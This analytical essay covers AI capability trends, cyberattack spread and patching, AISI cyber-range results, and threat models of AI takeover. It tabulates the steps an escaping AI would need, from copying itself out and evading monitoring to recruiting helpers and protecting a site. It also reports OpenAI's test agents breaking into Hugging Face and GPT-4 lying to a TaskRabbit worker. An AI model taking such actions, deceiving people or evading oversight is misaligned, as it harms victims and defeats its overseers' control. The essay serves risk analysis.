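Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. Naam is right that AI does far worse. In October, OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of tasks lasting two to four hours, eight months after METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete half of tasks lasting 12 hours.

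The growth rate is less clear. In OpenAI's table, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by about 10 percentage points, and the success rate at each length rose by 22 or 23 points between March and October. So in October the agents could handle tasks about four times as long as in March at the same success rate, a doubling every three and a half months. This is a crude calculation from four numbers, but the result is close to METR's trend. Naam's slower growth rate is for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and it covers June to October. Agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally may be improving faster than their ability to finish them reliably.

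### Scott Alexander's two gaps

In the Astral Codex Ten post that discussed Waymo's regulatory delay, Scott Alexander gives rough probabilities to compare the growth of AI capability with its spread. He defines two gaps that both start when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The diffusion gap lasts until AI actually does half of them. The superhuman gap lasts until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though not necessarily the same AI in every field.

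| | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion gap | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| Superhuman gap | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |

If both medians were right, superhuman AI would exist for six years before ordinary human-level AI was doing half of office work. Most employers, courts and regulators would still be learning from systems much weaker than the best ones. The safety record of those weaker systems would be poor evidence of how the superhuman ones behave. Physical work might be even further behind, since Alexander's diffusion gap covers only knowledge work.

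Alexander infers from the medians that superhuman AI comes first "in most timelines", but how likely this is also depends on the rest of each gap's probability distribution and on how the two gaps are related. If the gaps are independent and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve fitted to his numbers, superhuman AI arrives before diffusion reaches half of jobs about 64% of the time. This supports his conclusion but leaves about a 36% chance of the opposite order.

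The two gaps probably aren't independent. Alexander expects capable AI to manage its own adoption by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff, so rapid progress towards superhuman AI should shorten the diffusion gap too. A shortage of chips would lengthen both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the gaps, the chance that superhuman AI comes first rises to 70%, and with 0.9 it rises to 88%. The correlation could also be negative if rapid progress frightened governments into restricting AI at work, because short superhuman gaps would then go with long diffusion gaps. A correlation of -0.5 lowers the chance slightly, to 62%.

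Correlation has a larger effect on how much time people have to adapt. Suppose superhuman AI takes only one year. If the gaps are independent, the median diffusion gap is still ten years, so most workplaces have about nine more years before AI does half of their work. If the gaps are closely correlated, diffusion might take only about three years. Superhuman AI is then more likely to come first, but everyone has much less time to adapt. This seems worse for the safety argument than the independent case, because diffusion is no longer slow when capability grows fastest.

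These numbers are estimates. Nobody has observed either gap, because AI that could do 90% of knowledge work doesn't exist yet. Alexander bases his ten years for diffusion on personal computers, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs, and on the fact that AI has spread faster so far. He adds that he picked a figure economists wouldn't object to too strongly. For the superhuman gap, he relies on chess and Go, where programs went from beating professionals to beating everyone in a few years. Unlike most fields, those games have fixed rules and an immediate, clear result.

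The order also depends on how capable the AI has to be. Alexander's median estimate is ten years, the same as for diffusion, for an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He thinks such an AI might have to wait for each new technology to spread before developing the next. In the scenario he considers most likely, human-level AI arrives in 2031, and both mass automation and this stronger AI follow in the late 2030s.

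### Narayanan and Kapoor's replies

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, and that people often mistake them for measures of useful applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests whether someone can recall and apply memorised material. Preparing a legal filing requires judgement, and two good lawyers may disagree about what it should contain. They think that the easier a task is to score, the less it generally resembles professional work.

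METR's November results fit this argument well, and Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. But the argument is stronger as an explanation of why AI hasn't replaced lawyers than as evidence that AI can't speed up AI research. Much of that research is writing code and checking whether a metric improved. A laboratory could make rapid progress on such tasks and still need people to choose the research questions.

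Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins, because AI developers have long relied on AI. They doubt that more research always means more progress, and cite a study of over a billion citations across 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers have concentrated on popular ideas before, and neglected neural networks for decades.

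The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but replies that exponential growth is also gradual, even when it is very steep. This seems right, since Anthropic's pace could rise smoothly from 1.5 times the old rate to 2 and then 4 times before a regulator had finished its first consultation.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply, more fundamentally, that faster methods matter little until someone deploys the results. But a model that does AI research in the laboratory that built it is already deployed, because it has computing power, access to code and some influence over its successors, even if no customer has ever used it.

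### Are people already near the ceiling in forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can go far beyond human performance in many important fields. Some events are too random for even a very intelligent forecaster to predict well, and people may already predict them about as well as is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of people using simple automated tools. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

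The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this score to compare AI models with the public and with superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually well for years. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. In 2026 the institute reported that the leading models had passed the median member of the public but still trailed the superforecasters by about 20%. It estimated that gap at about a year of progress at recent rates and projected that AI would catch up in mid-2027, later than its October 2025 projection of late 2026.

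So far, the prediction has held. Even if AI catches up in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right, since they predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people. The test is also imperfect, because many of the institute's questions are about topics such as share prices and economic statistics, and individual superforecasters are easier to beat than a good team. The clearest evidence against them would be a model that outperformed the best teams on political questions and then kept improving.

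The AI Futures Project expects AI to forecast better than humans, though perhaps only by a small margin. It accepts that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that some error is unavoidable, but sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. Someone could have mistaken each earlier record for the limit. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters. Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters who did better, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, later improved on individuals by weighting the predictions of a crowd.

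A ceiling on forecasting accuracy would limit what AI could do with a plan that depended on predicting politics years ahead, but it wouldn't limit AI research in the same way. In the contest METR used to test its six models, volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in roughly two years, so they had evidently started far from the fastest possible time.

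## How fast digital attacks spread and how fast they are repaired

Breaking into computers is like AI research in that it is usually easy to check whether an attempt worked, and AI has improved at it quickly. It is also the clearest example of harm that doesn't have to wait for new equipment. Waymo has to buy a thousand cars to put another thousand driverless taxis on the road, but an attacker can often reach another thousand computers by running the same program for longer. The victims have already bought the computers and connected them to the internet, and one flaw can exist in millions of them because they run the same software.

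The slow diffusion of AI therefore gives little protection against this kind of harm. The spread of computers and networks matters more, and that happened decades ago. The damage from an attack depends largely on how quickly people notice it, stop it and repair what it broke.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak, partly from traffic that reached unused parts of the internet. During the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines that had the flaw it exploited, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

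Slammer's early growth followed the same logistic curve as the adoption of new technologies. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the growth rate k is about 0.08 per second, so the climb from 10% to 90% of vulnerable machines should take about 54 seconds. The same calculation gave about 30 years for electric motors in US factories. Slammer took longer than 54 seconds because its probes, which soon reached 55 million a second, clogged parts of the network.

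The worm flooded networks, which caused flight cancellations, put cash machines out of action and interfered with elections, even though it contained no instructions to destroy anything.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, so people had already noticed the problem, diagnosed it and agreed on a remedy. But the owners of tens of thousands of machines had not installed the patch.

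Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues call a quick response. Blocking reduced the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. They concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They also pointed out that a worm could stop spreading after ten minutes and stay dormant on the infected machines. People might then need hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never find some of those machines.

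### The CrowdStrike outage

An accident in 2024 shows even more clearly how the speeds of spread and repair differ. CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on Windows computers. On 19 July it sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes, about 8.5 million machines received the update and crashed.

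Cybersecurity Dive cites Microsoft's estimate that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to hospitals, airlines and other organisations that people depend on, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The failure of a small share of the world's computers can therefore cause a lot of physical disruption if such organisations rely on them.

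CrowdStrike found its mistake quickly, but withdrawing the update did not fix machines that had already crashed. Many kept restarting and could not stay online long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, a level within the normal weekly variation. Recovery therefore took almost 11 days, or about 200 times as long as the faulty update had been available. The percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected machines were repaired.

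This was a fairly easy case because the company knew exactly what it had sent and could tell customers how to remove it, and nobody was trying to break the machines again.

### The race between exploitation and patching

In a deliberate attack, the intruder often starts with a flaw that the software's maker either doesn't know about or has only recently fixed. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In the latest edition of Mandiant's annual report, exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch was released, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026*.

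This figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a minority of all flaws. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can also pull the average well below zero. Still, a fall of 70 days is large and means prompt patching no longer protects against many of the attacks that matter most.

Patching, meanwhile, has become slower. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as listed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully patched only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median number of these flaws each organisation had to fix also rose, from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

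The 43-day figure probably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, since most of the others were still open. The count also seems to start when an organisation detects the flaw on its own machines, which may be some time after the flaw became public. If exploitation begins 7 days before the patch and installation takes 43 days after it, attackers have about 50 days. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies of different flaws, but the true period is probably longer.

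Attackers may need only one unfixed flaw. If an organisation has 16 flaws to fix and an independent 90% chance of fixing each in time, it has only a 19% chance of fixing all 16 in time.

Organisations have become much faster at detecting intruders. According to Mandiant figures reported by SecurityWeek, the median time attackers spent inside a network before being detected fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 days in 2025. This is good evidence that societies can adapt to a digital threat, although most of the improvement came early and the median has risen since 2023, when it was 10 days. In 34% of cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider.

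### How well AI can attack networks

Those figures mostly predate the AI models that are best at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how quickly models' hacking abilities are growing. Like METR, it estimates how long a task a model can complete, but it uses only cybersecurity tasks and usually requires an 80% chance of success. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

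In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete autonomously was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length would grow about 3-fold in a year at the first rate and about 6-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, though AISI said it was too early to tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

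AISI has the same measurement problem as METR. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out.

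Short tasks also omit much of what makes a real attack difficult, since an intruder has to carry out many steps in order across several machines. AISI tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The table shows how many attempts completed the full attack.

| Results reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
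|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (includes industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (well-protected company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

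AISI acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the simulated networks behind the April result had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier targets than many real ones. AISI built Zero Energy partly to address this weakness. It has stronger protections, and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find.

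*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to take control of the target systems in Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. A company would pay a team of experts far more for the same work.

Several test conditions still favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards and some of the network's protections, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than intended. The network had automated protection software, but no security staff watched for intruders or tried to remove them. It was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company.

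Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He advised dealing with flaws within hours, whereas the median time Verizon reports is 43 days.

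If a model worked as quickly in a real network, it could finish in less than a twentieth of the 14 days that a typical intruder goes undetected. But it might also be easier to catch, because an AI agent that tries many things in 15 hours may set off more alarms than a human intruder who can wait for weeks to avoid attention. AISI has not yet published a result that settles this.

### The Hugging Face attack

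Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so it had noticed within five days of the start, much sooner than the typical victim does. OpenAI took longer to recognise its own part, even though it was running the agents. According to its technical report on the incident, it found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

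Nine days is very fast compared with regulators or product recalls, but the attack lasted only about three days. It ended before either company had publicly identified it and a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks. Both companies survived and outsiders could study what had happened, which fits the claim that early failures are visible and survivable. But the response came too late to limit the attack.

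Nine days is also not a reliable upper limit. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and it had an obvious place to look once Hugging Face had described the intrusion. If a criminal group ran agents on rented computers in several countries, investigators might have neither advantage.

### Does AI favour defenders?

The models that find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who have some advantages. A developer has the source code and can test it before release. Once the developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the new version, attackers can't use that flaw against them. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, good enough AI might eventually find nearly all of them.

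Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to its model Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. After a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model.

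Mozilla's result comes from nearly the best conditions for defence. Mozilla controls its own code and employs people who can fix it, and most users' browsers install updates automatically.

Much of the world's software is open source, which means that anyone can read and reuse the code, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic also used its models to search these projects and reported what it found to the people who maintain them. Openwall (2026), which runs mailing lists for security specialists, carried a copy of the project's totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November:

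| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled in a little over five months, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day on average, while maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no others.

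The actual repair record is probably somewhat better than these counts suggest. Anthropic doesn't always learn when maintainers quietly fix a flaw. It also sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some of those will be false alarms. The totals for the two dates aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November count, which made it lower than October's (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

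In another respect, the count overstates how many flaws have been fixed, because it treats a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a correction. Users may install it months later or not at all. Slammer spread through machines whose owners had not installed an available patch. A patch can even increase the danger for users who are slow to install it, since attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

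The reported flaws are only a small part of what the models found. By November the models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace. Some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly because they can't write patches fast enough.

AI can also write patches, and this seems to work well when a company is fixing its own code. Anthropic says that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. When AISI tested one of its own systems, every model it tried found something worth patching. But somebody still has to decide that a patch is safe to release, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Even if AI could find and fix a flaw instantly, the whole process would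 still take 43 days if installation took that long.

Glasswing gives defenders only temporary early access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that models anyone can download and run trail the best private ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. Defenders therefore have roughly that long before similar abilities are available without safeguards. By 2 November, more than six months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported to them.

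The claim that AI favours defenders looks true of organisations like Mozilla and doubtful for everyone else, at least for now. It may become true more generally in the long run, if developers use AI to remove most flaws before release. Anthropic expects this, but warns that the transition is dangerous because people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly. Attackers choose their targets, so the safety of the best-defended organisations doesn't help much if a power company or hospital is several months behind on repairs.

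### Why old industrial equipment is slow to repair

Repairs are likely to be slowest in places such as power stations, factories and waterworks. A water company might control its pumps with a computer it bought twenty years ago. The manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. If a patch does exist, the company will want to test it first, because a bad update could itself make the pumps fail, just as a faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage. The company may also have to stop the pumps to install the patch.

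Even a well-run plant may therefore wait until its next planned shutdown to install a patch. If it shuts down for maintenance once a year and patches appear at random times, the average wait is six months. Equipment that nobody can patch has to be replaced, so fleet turnover again limits the speed of repair. Replacing 5% of the controllers each year, oldest first, would take 20 years to cover them all.

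Slow physical change increases the risk from digital attacks, although it is usually an argument for safety in this debate. The old machines are already connected, and because they are replaced slowly, their flaws persist while the attackers' software improves every few months.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh advises organisations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. This is sensible for a forgotten office server, but if a water company cut the remote connection it uses to run pumps across a whole region, it would have to hire people to visit the pumps.

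One advantage of old equipment is that people can often still run it by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations, operated the switches themselves and restored power within about six hours, though some control systems were still not fully working more than two months later. A newer grid that nobody knew how to run without computers might have recovered more slowly.

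AI is also getting better at attacking industrial networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of such a network, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The following month, the newer version completed the attack three times in ten. A plant on a yearly maintenance schedule might not have installed any patches in that time.

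### What a cyber catastrophe would still need

No cyber incident so far has come near an existential catastrophe. One of the most expensive was NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01% of the world's output that year. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days after the attack.

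Incidents like these end because the damage stops and the repairs continue. Suppose attackers disable a fraction a of the working machines every day, and technicians restore a fraction r of the broken ones. The share of machines out of action then settles at:

share broken in the long run = a/(a + r)

After a single attack, no more machines are disabled, so repairs eventually bring the share of broken machines down to zero, however bad the first day was. If attackers instead keep disabling 10% of the working machines each day while technicians restore 10% of the broken ones, the broken share settles at half and stays there for as long as the attack continues.

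To cause lasting damage, an attacker would have to keep finding new ways in as fast as people closed the old ones. A sufficiently capable AI system might manage this, in which case the speed of recovery from the Slammer worm or the CrowdStrike outage would be a very poor guide to people's safety. But an AI system also needs working computers, electricity and networks, so it would have to protect some of them for its own use to keep running. People could also disconnect the machines they needed most, though this would cause serious disruption.

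A worldwide computer outage lasting months could kill very many people. Cities depend on computers to order food, treat water and keep the power on, and few organisations could return to paper quickly. But some regions depend on computers much less than others, and survivors would still have books, tools, farmland and people who knew how to repair things. Anyone arguing that cyberattacks alone threaten human existence has to explain how the damage would also reach those regions and what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

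## Whether AI could cause irreversible physical harm without robots

An AI system would have to act outside computer networks to harm people who barely depend on computers, and factories will probably need years to make enough robots for that. But people already take instructions from software. Delivery drivers follow an app's route, and warehouse staff fetch the items listed on a screen. An AI system that could pay, persuade or deceive enough people might be able to start acting outside computer networks without robots.

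### Karnofsky's argument

The best-known version of this argument is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could win if they attacked people, leaving aside why they might attack. He assumes the systems can do whatever a skilled person could do while working remotely from a computer, so his argument doesn't rely on superintelligence.

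They would win, he thinks, by outnumbering people. He assumes that training such a system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then provide:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

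People could still switch the computers off, so the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. A human ally could buy the property, and it would look like an ordinary business to the authorities. From there the copies could recruit more people, break into computer systems, develop weapons and build military equipment until they could defeat human armies, or at least deter an attack on the site.

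Karnofsky's estimate of the number of AI copies looks too high for the near future. A similar calculation for a present-day model gives at most about 50,000 copies. His figure is higher because he assumes a far larger training run relative to the compute needed to run each copy. A system with 50,000 copies would be about the size of a large company's workforce, and it would have to expand enormously to gain an advantage in numbers over people.

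Karnofsky also thinks that deploying AI slowly might not make it safer. If human-level AI used only a small part of the world's computers, an escaped system could take over or rent some of the rest and would face few rival AI systems. He borrows researcher Carl Shulman's comparison of this world to dry tinder waiting for a spark. The argument assumes that suitable computers would be easy to get. AI companies currently buy almost every advanced chip they can, so to get thousands of them, a system would have to outbid those companies or steal from them.

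The later steps in Karnofsky's argument involve robots, as the AI copies set up factories and build drones. He therefore shows how AI might begin to gain physical power without robots, but not that it could finish without them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They expect such a system to get money online, pay or trick people into doing physical work, and use existing laboratories and factories.

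The book includes a story in which a system called Sable does this. It copies itself out of its developer's computers, acquires money and helpers, and eventually causes a pandemic. The survivors need AI to find treatments and replace lost workers, so they give it more computers and robots. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story only as an example, since nobody can know how a disaster would happen.

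Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict the outcome without predicting the method, just as you can be confident that the best chess program will beat you even though you can't guess its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time would usually beat the best program. An AI system that starts without hands, property or legal standing also has a handicap, and nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for it. A review in Lawfare similarly criticizes their book for not settling whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

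### Where the plan could fail

The two arguments need roughly the same steps, and each step could fail:

| What the system must do | How it might do it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Escape its developer's control | Copy itself elsewhere, or do hidden work on the developer's servers | Monitoring, limits on outgoing data, a shortage of chips |
| Get money | Online work, trading, theft | Identity checks, frozen accounts, competition from firms using similar AI |
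| Get people to act for it | Wages, deception, threats, promises | People refuse, make mistakes or call the police |
| Protect a site | Use a company that people legally own | Its power use, purchases or staff attract attention |
| Gain a decisive weapon | Take over existing weapons or make new ones | Physical safeguards, missing skills, slow construction |
| Prevent recovery | Continue the attack, or control the survivors | Isolated communities, failing power and equipment |

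*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. For example, AI is now good at breaking into computer networks, but that is weak evidence that it could run a secret factory.

AI systems have already obtained money and help on a small scale. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X. A year earlier, testers had GPT-4 ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. But a developer ran Truth Terminal's account, and a tester carried out GPT-4's actions on the website.

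An AI system could approach far more people to ask for help than a human criminal could, but this would also make it easier to catch. If one approach in 1,000 produced a helper and one in 100 led to a report to the authorities, 5,000 approaches would produce about five helpers, with a 99.3% chance of at least one, and about 50 reports. Those reports would help catch the system only if someone connected them. The US Federal Trade Commission received about 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, so 50 more might not stand out.

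Current systems probably can't carry out the whole plan. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's AI could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### Can AI out-persuade trained people?

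Even a very capable AI could still have difficulty getting people to help it if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI persuasion. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

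The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved it:

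| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Each lead had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. During the coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even then, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

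AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion also depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy, and people were very bad at noticing which persuaders had told them falsehoods. Both of these would make it easier for an AI system to deceive people.

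Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters a great deal for elections but perhaps less for a takeover plan, because someone who sends money or hands over a password has to be convinced only once.

### Does a £1 donation test the prediction?

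In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

This is a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Donating goes against a person's narrow financial interest, but many people want to help children and would be glad they gave. Participants also risked at most £1, which the researchers had just given them. The prediction is more naturally about acts people would regret, such as sending their savings to a stranger or letting an intruder into their workplace. It also applies particularly to teams of trained people with simple automated tools, whereas these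 canvassers worked alone and by text.

The result still counts somewhat against the prediction, because AI clearly outperformed professionals at changing what people did as well as what they said they believed. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either kind of conversation. A more direct test would involve tricking people out of their savings, which no ethics committee would allow.

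Even if the prediction is right, we might not be much safer, because people can help an AI system without acting against their own interest. A driver paid well to deliver a crate benefits from the job and may have no reason to ask what is inside. Fraudsters also already persuade people to act against their own interest, and Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. An AI system no more persuasive than an ordinary fraudster might find enough helpers if it could talk to thousands of people at once.

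### When the work needs skilled hands

A willing helper may still lack the skills to do the job, especially when the job is making a biological weapon, because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners overcome this barrier.

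In a randomized trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

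Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI gave no visible advantage on the main measure. AI users often received wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With the rates they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

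AI may also have helped slightly. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the procedures. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

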